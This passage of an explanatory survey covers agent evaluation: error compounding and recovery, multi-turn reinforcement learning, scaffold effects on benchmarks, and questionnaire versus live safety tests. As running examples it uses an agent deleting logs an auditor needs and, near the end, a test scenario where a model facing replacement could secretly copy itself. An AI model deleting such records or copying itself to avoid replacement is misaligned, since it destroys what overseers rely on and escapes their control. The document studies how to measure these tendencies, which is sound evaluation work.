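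The chance of recovery also changes during a run, so a single value of r is a simplification. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tried two remedies on 312 failed runs by phone agents. Rewinding to just before the mistake and letting the agent try again improved results by 8.8 percentage points when the mistake came early and 3.4 points when it came late. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying one correct recovery action had almost no effect early in the run but improved results by 5.9 points late in the run.

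An agent can't recover from some mistakes. The disk-space agent can remove a half-written archive from a full disk and try something else, but it can't restore logs it has deleted. Suppose that it deletes them with probability 1% at each of 50 steps. A single-step score of 1% doesn't determine the share of runs that lose the logs, which also depends on how the deletions are spread across runs. The share is 39% if the steps are independent, but it could be as low as 1% if all the deletions fall in the same few runs, or as high as 50% if no run contains more than one. Yang and colleagues derived this kind of upper limit for invalid actions.

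### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant over a run, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

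The growing length of the prompt or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models showed the same effect. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

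When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes didn't make them less accurate, even at turn 100 with every earlier answer wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. An option score read before any reasoning measures the model when self-conditioning is strongest, so it could make an agent look worse at recovering from mistakes than it is when it reasons.

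Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports an extreme case of a model that counted perfectly but did not recover on its own from an inserted error. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, kept a ledger for 400 steps and numbered each entry. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A test on the model's ordinary states would have shown 100% counting accuracy without revealing the failure to recover.

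The behavior of the newest models is less clear. Sinha and colleagues' result on reasoning covers one family of models from 2025, and Serval tested a small model from the same family. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are worse at correcting without outside feedback. If so, step accuracy could keep rising while r falls. The METR attribution suggests otherwise, at least for tasks where the agent can run its code and see what fails.

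One possible remedy is to hide the mistake from the model. In Sinha and colleagues' task, accuracy improved when the model saw only the most recent turns. But an agent's mistakes also change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) had other models continue 319 runs in which an agent had already saved a wrong value, and found that cleaning the history hurt performance. Scored prompts that someone has tidied up have the same problem. If the prompt leaves out a failed command but the server still contains its effects, the prompt misleads the model about the situation.

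The multiplication rule also underestimates how many runs are free of mistakes when mistakes cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that when an agent made a tool call outside the standard sequence for a task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Suppose that an agent gets 95% of its steps right, but its mistakes come in streaks that last five steps on average. About 78% of its 20-step runs then contain no mistakes, compared with 36% for an agent with the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent.

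### Training that improved runs but not steps

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery and ordinary steps separately. It compared Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts whole tasks over many turns and receives a reward that usually depends on whether it succeeds.

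The study used two tasks, FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, because a program can score single actions in both. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses an icy grid with holes, and the program calculates the exact value of each move, assuming that every later move is optimal. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits code, sees which tests fail and revises it, and the score is the share of tests the code passes. This score measures the code exactly but is an imperfect measure of the step's value, because a failed attempt can still show the agent what to fix.

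The researchers took equal numbers of situations from the runs of the untrained model and the trained one. In each situation, they sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average scores. They then repeated the comparison after introducing a mistake. In FrozenLake, the mistake was a random move away from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model changed the code so that it passed fewer tests.

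| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after a mistake where the trained model's actions were better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task success after a mistake, untrained model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Task success after a mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model did better than the untrained model after mistakes. In ordinary situations, its actions were on average no better, and perhaps slightly worse. In the recovery formula, training raised r without lowering e.

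Injected mistakes may differ from the ones agents make, and Zhu and colleagues call these situations proxies. But they also collected 191 failed tool calls from the two models' own runs on BFCL, a function-calling test. The trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

Step scores and whole-run rewards gradually diverged during training on DeepCoder-MT. The average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average step score fell by 0.097. A developer who tracked only the step score would have concluded that the training was harmful. Part of the fall may be due to the choice of situations, since all 512 came from the untrained model's runs and the trained model may rarely have reached some of them. This problem affects the comparison in the table less because half of its situations came from the trained model.

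An agent that relies on repairing its mistakes needs time to do so. Zhu and colleagues limited the number of turns and measured the share of tasks that at least one of eight runs solved:

| Task | Untrained, 25% of turns | Trained, 25% of turns | Untrained, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
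| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The trained model was ahead on every task with all the turns available, but level or behind with a quarter of them. On DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, an agent could in principle solve every task in one turn, so the short limit did not make those tasks impossible. A single-step test has the shortest possible turn limit, so it measures these agents under the condition where their training helps least.

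This trade-off depends on how the reward works. A reward based only on the final result gives the model little reason to avoid a mistake it has time to fix. When the turn limit varied during training, step scores no longer fell, and the trained model solved 38.1% of DeepCoder-MT tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. A method that assigns credit to individual steps also improved ordinary actions on FrozenLake, though not consistently on DeepCoder-MT. Step scores may therefore track success well for one training method and badly for another.

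Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the models' actions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The untrained model gave the trained model's actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But the log-probability of a whole successful run by the trained model was about 228 higher under the trained model than under the untrained one, compared with 26 for the untrained model's successful runs. Small differences at each step can add up to a very different distribution of runs. However, the two results are not fully comparable, because only the whole-run figures include the written reasoning.

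The step comparisons come from one small model and two simple tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to frontier agents. But the comparisons show that a step score can move in the opposite direction from task success. The trained model's advantage was visible in single actions once the situations included mistakes, which suggests that adding such situations to single-step prompts could help. For the disk-space agent, a researcher could add prompts in which an archive command has just failed and left a partial file.

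### Taking the highest-scoring action at every step

An agent can also act on option scores directly, which removes most of the other differences between a scored prompt and a live run. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents. Jev is a commercial model that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without generating text. In five games, the researchers listed the legal actions at every step, executed the one Jev rated most probable and gave the model the result. They ran Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B the same way, using the probabilities these models assigned to the option labels.

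The agent chose from a complete menu of actions in situations it had reached. A program or an exact calculation supplied a reference action for each situation, even after the agent had made mistakes. The table shows step accuracy and success, which in Blackjack is the share of hands won.

| Task | Jev, success | Jev, steps | Qwen, success | Qwen, steps | Gemma, success | Gemma, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
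| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 35.1% | 17.9% | 54.5% | 22.2% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 42.2% | 35.2% | 51.1% | 42.7% | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| BabyAI-Text (grid navigation) | 20.8% | 8.6% | 16.8% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| FrozenLake (slippery version) | 13.4% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| Blackjack | 42.6% | 90.0% | 41.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% | 78.1% |

Multiplying step accuracies greatly underestimates how often Jev completes TextWorld games. The reference program needed 9.5 steps on average, so Jev's step accuracy of 35.2% would imply a success rate below 0.01%, but Jev completed 42.2% of the games. Many actions that differ from the reference program's are harmless or equally good.

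Step accuracy ranks the three models in the same order as success on all five tasks. The match is closer than on recorded phone and web tasks, probably because the researchers measured accuracy in situations the agents reached themselves. But measuring it that way requires the live runs, so it saves no work. An agent that gets stuck also keeps taking wrong steps until the game ends, which lowers both its step accuracy and its success rate.

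Step accuracy and success over full runs no longer give the same ranking when simple strategies are included. In Blackjack, a player who never risks going over 21 makes the optimal choice 68.6% of the time but wins 42.6% of hands, the same as Jev. Luck decides most hands, so step accuracy is probably the better measure of skill there. In FrozenLake, random moves are optimal slightly more often than Qwen's (28.0%), but they reach the goal less often (6.6%).

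Scores on separate single decisions were a worse guide. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of 37 datasets, which covered areas such as sentiment, exam questions and content moderation, but Qwen completed far more tasks on ALFWorld. General skill at choosing options is therefore not enough to rank agents. The datasets tested different skills from the games, so scores on ALFWorld situations might still have predicted the result.

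In BabyAI-Text, Jev's accuracy depended heavily on how far into a mission it was scored. On the first step, Jev chose the reference action 52% of the time. From the seventh step on, it did so 7% of the time, less than the 17% expected from random choice. Jev kept walking into walls and objects, which left its view unchanged, so the next prompt was almost the same and Jev tended to make the same choice again. A researcher who scored only opening situations would have greatly overestimated how well Jev plays.

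Similar loops appeared on ALFWorld, where 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two. In 21 of the 134 games, it repeated one action at least ten times in a row and got an identical response each time, even though the prompt contained the full history. This happened partly because the most probable action was always executed. Jev's top option on ALFWorld had an average probability of 43%. If that probability stayed constant, an agent that sampled its actions would choose the option ten times in a row only about once in 4,600 attempts. Deußer and colleagues did not test sampling, so it is unclear how many failed games would have succeeded with it.

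Jev's probabilities were also less trustworthy in the games. On single decisions with a list of options, the median gap between its stated probabilities and its accuracy was 2.8 percentage points. In the games, the gap ranged from 10 points in Blackjack to 47 in BabyAI-Text. Some of this gap arises because some reference programs follow one route when several would work, so other good moves are counted as wrong. But in FrozenLake, where every optimal move counts as correct, Jev gave its top option an average probability of about 70%, and that option was right 30% of the time.

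Jev's mistakes in FrozenLake were far from independent. It moved right or down, toward the goal, in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, although the safest move was often left or up, against a wall. The problem largely disappeared when each option listed the squares where the agent might end up. Jev could choose well when it was given the consequences of each move, but it did not work them out from the rules.

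A single mistake can also outweigh a better average. Qwen had the higher step accuracy on TextWorld but lost 8 of the 10 easy cooking games by cooking an ingredient that the recipe left raw, while Jev completed all ten.

None of the three models reasoned before choosing, and agents that do would probably loop less. But *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that reasoning alone may not be enough. Agents that judged one step at a time left the correct path early and rarely recovered, while agents that looked ahead at the consequences of their actions recovered much more often.

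### Equal success from different steps

Two agents can also have the same success rate but be good at different steps. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites that record what the agent has seen and done. A typical task is to find the one product that meets several conditions and add it to the cart. The paper splits success into exploration (finding the right item) and execution (completing the task after finding it).

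| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |

The three agents have similar success rates, but UI-TARS takes nearly twice as many actions as Fara, which tends to commit to an item early. A scored prompt that shows the right product and has the agent choose the next action would test only execution. It would rank GUI-Owl first and UI-TARS last, the reverse of their order by success rate. The differences in success rate are small enough to be noise, so the reversal may not be real, but the execution scores clearly do not show which agent finds more of the right items.

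Larger agents did better at both stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 85.3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 82.7%, with execution rates of 93.7% and 92.4%. A test of execution alone would therefore have separated the strong agents from the weak ones, but it would have understated the gap because most of the weak agents' failures came during exploration. The gap also widened as tasks got harder. When the number of misleading products rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the others lost between 26% and 49%.

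Multiplying Fara's exploration and execution rates gives 35.5%, almost exactly its measured success rate of 35.7%. The product is accurate because the execution rate comes only from runs in which Fara had already found the right item, so it reflects the situations and histories that Fara's own exploration produced.

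## How much the scaffold changes the result

Suppose the disk-space agent reads early in a run that an auditor needs the logs. If its scaffold keeps that message in the prompt, the model might delete the logs 5% of the time at step 40. If the scaffold cuts the message to save room, the same model on the same server might delete them 58% of the time.

The trajectory formula includes this effect in π(a | h). Written out, that term is:

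π(a | h) = Σ P(y | prompt(h)), over every response y that the scaffold parses as action a

P is the probability that the model gives a particular response to a given prompt, and it doesn't depend on the scaffold. But the scaffold determines what text prompt(h) contains, which responses count as action a, and what happens next, such as whether an error message comes back and how many steps remain.

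### What each part of a scaffold does

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with interchangeable parts. They tested it with four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

They first varied the visible history. One version kept everything and ended the run when the history outgrew the context window, the most text the model can read at once. Other versions replaced old command outputs with short stubs, had the model summarize older messages, or did both. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the versions that shortened the history solved 35.7 percentage points more SWE-bench tasks on average. With 128,000 tokens, the difference was 2.7 points.

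Most of this benefit came from runs that no longer ended early. At comparable points in a run, the agents were doing much the same kind of work with or without shortening, but this measure is too coarse to show whether a particular warning was kept. Some versions let the model retrieve the full text behind a stub, but in 36 of 64 settings no model ever did. So if a scaffold removes a message about an auditor, the model usually won't see it again.

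Fan and colleagues also varied planning and the tool set. With planning on, the model kept a written plan that the scaffold added to every later prompt. With only the command line, the model had no separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of SWE-bench tasks solved.

| Model | Plan and all tools | No plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
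| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The plan kept the smallest model going long enough to attempt a fix. It led the largest model to stop sooner, mainly by skipping checks after the fix, which cut its cost by about 30%. Without the file tools, the smallest model often called tools that no longer existed. With only the command line, Mistral did much worse on SWE-bench but somewhat better on Terminal-Bench, so whether a scaffold change helps or hurts can depend on the task.

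The wording of a tool's description also matters. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added one sentence to a tool's description, saying that the tool was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. A similar sentence in an archiving tool's description could make the disk-space agent look cautious.

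Other parts of the scaffold act after the model responds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that one scaffold supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, ends the episode after a malformed tool call, while another lets the agent continue.

Retries also depend on how the scaffold is designed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold, found that models start almost all repairs themselves. The outcome often depends on whether the scaffold returns the failure in a form the model can use. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) allowed zero to five rounds of replanning after a failure, and the second round resolved most of the recoverable failures.

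Limits on steps and response length can end a run before the agent recovers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B in two coding scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. On one set of 445 tasks, 34 OpenCode runs ended at the length limit, and 33 of them failed.

A scored prompt can include the history, the plan and the tool descriptions, because the model reads them as text before acting, but not the effects of retries and limits, which come after it acts.

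### Claims about models and claims about systems

Suppose two agents score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain that this difference can support one of two claims, depending on the setup. If both models ran in the same scaffold with the same budget, the difference is evidence about the models under that scaffold. If each model came with a scaffold that its developers had tuned, the difference is evidence about two complete systems, and the better score may not be due to the model at all. Showing that either result holds when conditions change would require tests under several conditions.

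Giving every model the same scored prompt can support a researcher's claim that a training method makes models more careful, but only under the conditions in that prompt. A company choosing between two server agents needs to compare whole systems, each a model with its scaffold. The test can't support that comparison unless the prompt comes from the products being compared.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

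In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) kept the models and tasks fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running code. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was the ReAct loop of reasoning and tool calls. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Reasoning mode was off throughout.

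The table shows accuracy at Level 2. It excludes attempts disrupted by a software fault, all of which were by Claude models in the second and third scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
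| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A different model ranks first on each scaffold. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is 28 points, for Opus. Counting the disrupted attempts as wrong halves this gap to 14 points. Noise also inflates such gaps, because the best of three scores is always at least as high as the worst, even if the scaffolds are equally good.

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, the gap shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace concluded that the prediction had failed there.

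That conclusion depends on ReAct, which had an interactive web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' web search and lacked their text editor. Only the second and third scaffolds had the same tools, so only they can be compared cleanly. Between those two, the Level 2 difference was 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. At Level 1, it was 25 points for Haiku and at most 3 for every other model. These results fit the prediction within the Claude family, and the 28-point gap for Opus may be largely due to the tools. Gemini is an exception, with an 11-point difference at Level 2 despite being one of the stronger models.

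Larger studies mostly found that stronger models vary less across scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less (rank correlation −0.76). But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average, still varied by 9 points in the share of tasks it completed in full. Each combination ran only once, so some of this variation is noise. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate coding scaffolds lost much of their advantage over a minimal one as models improved, although the trend was smoother for Qwen models than for DeepSeek models.

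### What the SWE-bench leaderboard can show

Uncontrolled comparisons suggest that scaffolds matter more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where teams submit results from their own agents. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points. The top thirty submissions spanned only 8.8 points.

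Five combinations of model and scaffold appeared more than once, and their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. A scaffold effect smaller than roughly that is hard to tell from the effect of submitting again. Some of the difference may not be noise, because teams may have changed their scaffolds between submissions. Scores for one combination, submitted under the same name, ranged over 23 points.

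The analysis also tried to separate the contributions of models and scaffolds with an additive fit:

score = baseline + scaffold effect + model effect

The fit used 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The estimated scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9 points. Together, the two accounted for 98.9% of the variation in scores.

Few of these scaffolds ran the same models, so the fit compares many of them indirectly. If scaffold X beats Y by 10 points with one model, and Y beats Z by 5 points with another, the fit puts X 15 points above Z. This is valid only if the difference between any two scaffolds is the same for every model.

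The fit assumes that the difference between two scaffolds is the same for every model. That it accounts for 98.9% of the variation is weak evidence for this assumption, because it estimates 16 numbers (one baseline, nine scaffold differences and six model differences) from only 20 scores. Fitting that many numbers to random scores would account for about 79% of the variation on average. More direct tests contradict the assumption. In nine cases, the same two scaffolds had run the same two models, and in six of these the difference between the scaffolds changed significantly with the model. In two of the six, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with the other.

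Teams also choose which model to use and tune their scaffolds for it, so a scaffold's estimated effect includes the team's skill and effort. The fit can show that scaffold and model differences were of similar size among these 20 combinations, but it can't predict how much a scaffold would help a model that has never run in it.

### Scaffold effects and ordinary reruns

To interpret a difference between scaffolds, a researcher has to know how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

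On the larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it cut off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. In accounting work, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found an average difference of 1.2 points between two scaffolds across eight models, and only one model's difference was clearly above the noise.

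The typical leaderboard gap of 15.6 points is hard to reconcile with these results unless much of it comes from something else. The leaderboard includes early and experimental scaffolds, while Liu and Han compared three mature ones. Poor integration with the benchmark can also lower a scaffold's score. Liu and Han cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

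A small τ-bench comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. They ran three models in the benchmark's four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Tool calling with examples | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (no written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

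GPT-4o solved four fewer of the 15 tasks with ReAct than with tool calling, a drop of 27 percentage points. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the Sonnet run with tool calling without changes, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. If two outcomes in 15 typically change between runs, the best and worst of four identical scaffolds would differ by about two tasks. The observed gaps were three or four tasks, and no difference between scaffolds on the same model was statistically significant.

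ReAct did come last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the same scaffold would come last for all three about one time in 16. That is suggestive, but the models were tested on the same 15 tasks, so their results weren't independent.

### How well scaffolds agree about models

A scaffold that raises every model's score by 10 points changes no ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, therefore measured how far two scaffolds agree about which models are better, using nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure works like agreement between two examiners. For a large number of tasks, it is approximately:

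agreement = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)]

V(model) is the variance due to differences between models that hold across scaffolds. V(model × scaffold) is the variance due to advantages that particular models have in particular scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, agreement is 0.5, and adding tasks can't raise it.

Estimated agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has agents reproduce published research. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard), mainly because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The data support a difference between the two benchmarks but can't establish whether agreement on Online-Mind2Web is negligible or moderate.

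Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of rankings is 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. On Online-Mind2Web, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, while testing the models in more scaffolds would raise it far more.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average. Suppose one scaffold gives the agent the text of web pages and another gives it screenshots. The agent might solve 40 tasks with either scaffold, another 20 that depend on long text only with the first, and another 20 that depend on layout only with the second. It solves 60 tasks with each scaffold, but the outcome differs on 40. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that task-specific differences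 between scaffolds were larger than those between models.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran their Qwen model in two scaffolds. The outcome differed on 134 of 570 cases, but 75 of these favored one scaffold and 59 the other, so the overall success rates were within 3 points of each other. They counted a case as a success if at least two of three runs succeeded, which reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it, so some of these disagreements are probably due to chance. When Liu and Han repeated their runs with two Qwen models, they looked at tasks that only one of two scaffolds had solved. The same scaffold did better again 5 times, and the other did better 7 times.

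A scored prompt about one dilemma is like a single task, so its score may depend heavily on the scaffold even if the model's average score over many dilemmas does not.

### The same rules in five scaffolds

Most scaffold comparisons measure capability. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measures whether agents in a simulated bank follow its rules, which is closer to propensity. Under one rule, for example, customers may withdraw from a loan only within 14 days of signing. A program checked what each agent did and said, and counted a case as correct if the agent broke no rules and did everything it should have.

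Four open-weight models handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. One scaffold, the pipeline, looked up all the relevant records first, then asked the model for one decision, and for another after the customer replied. Another, the tool loop, left the lookups to the model. The other three were variants of the tool loop. One made the model search for the bank's rules, one added a long customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review each action and message.

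| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differed by 4.8 points, similar to the small average effects of most scaffolds in Gringras's study. But the Qwen model ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules, a spread of 11.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A test of whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this pattern needs confirmation.

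The reviewer reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. It did not help with the 14-day limit, plausibly because the reviewing copy made the same mistakes in counting days. The long history raised violations slightly, to 11.1%, although nothing in it was relevant to the rules.

The pipeline is the closest of the five to a single-step prompt, because the model receives all the evidence and decides at once. Every model scored within 4 points of its tool-loop result, and the models ranked in essentially the same order. This is encouraging for scored prompts about clear rules when the prompt contains the real policy and records. However, the models wrote out their decisions instead of choosing from a menu, and Huyut switched reasoning off, so scoring the options in a menu could still give a different result.

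### What a bare prompt can predict

A prompt that describes the full disk in a few sentences and lists four actions has an implicit scaffold. It includes no tool definitions, earlier commands or plan, and its parser accepts only four letters. Real scaffolds add much more text. Liu and Han measured the instructions and tool definitions sent with every step at about 800 tokens for mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 for OpenCode and 16,600 for Claude Code.

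A bare prompt gives one score for each model, so it can't match several scaffolds that produce different rates. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the logs in 10%, 20% and 60% of runs in three scaffolds. The single number with the smallest mean squared error is their average, 30%, and even that has a root-mean-square error of about 22 percentage points. A bare prompt could have a larger error, because nothing guarantees that its score will be close to the average.

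Rankings have a similar limit. Even a perfect measure of each model's average performance across scaffolds would correlate with the models' results in any one scaffold at only about the square root of the agreement between scaffolds. Based on Hardy and colleagues' estimates, that correlation would be about 0.39 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.92 for CORE-Bench Hard. A bare prompt can therefore be a reasonable way to compare models only where scaffolds agree.

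Researchers can avoid much of this problem by scoring prompts saved from the agent's own runs, if they save the exact text the scaffold sends and score commands in the format it accepts. The result is an estimate for that scaffold, so they have to save new prompts if the scaffold's instructions or memory change.

Anything the scaffold does after the response needs a separate estimate. If the model proposes deleting the logs 20% of the time and a reviewer blocks 60% of those proposals, the scaffold deletes the logs 8% of the time at that step. The reviewer's decision is also a response to a prompt, so the researcher can score it the same way. But a blocked agent may try again with a different command, and measuring how often that succeeds requires live runs.

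## Whether models do with tools what they say they would do

A prompt saved from the disk-space agent's run can reproduce its instructions, history and command format, but if the model chooses to delete the logs, no logs are actually deleted. Many propensity tests are much less like a live run, because they describe a situation in a few sentences and ask what the model would do. In Song and colleagues' comparison, models' answers matched their most common behavior on about half of the traits, which suggests that the difference between such tests and a live run matters.

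### The argument against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers say little about how safe an agent is. Their targets are tests that give a model short descriptions of scenarios, usually with listed options, and draw conclusions about broad traits such as safety. They include MACHIAVELLI, although its games run for many steps. The argument has four steps:

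1. Safety is a tendency across many uses and situations, so a questionnaire can measure it only if two generalizations hold. Scaffold-generalization means that answers to descriptions carry over to what the model does in the real situation, inside a scaffold. Situation-generalization means that behavior can be generalized across the real situations that matter.
2. A model answering questions and an agent built on it differ in their inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing.
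3. Each of these differences affects behavior.
4. Scaffold-generalization is therefore probably false, and anyone who relies on it needs strong evidence. Without that evidence, safety tests have to put agents in realistic situations.

The first step is hard to dispute for a claim as broad as "this model is safe". But situation-generalization is as much a problem for live runs as for questionnaires, since an agent that behaves well on one server may not do so on another, so only scaffold-generalization is an objection to questionnaires in particular.

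To show how inputs differ, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads about the replacement and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it will. The agent sees a workspace with lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a competitor and one cheerful email announcing the update. Nothing there mentions copying, so the agent would have to notice the email and think of copying itself without being prompted.

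Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that small changes in wording can change a model's answer. If two descriptions of the same situation get different answers, at least one is a wrong prediction. This is a good reason not to rely on one prompt, but agents are sensitive to wording too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging over wordings would help, because behaviors often differ in kind rather than degree. Option scores avoid much of that difficulty, since the probability of a particular action can be averaged across wordings.

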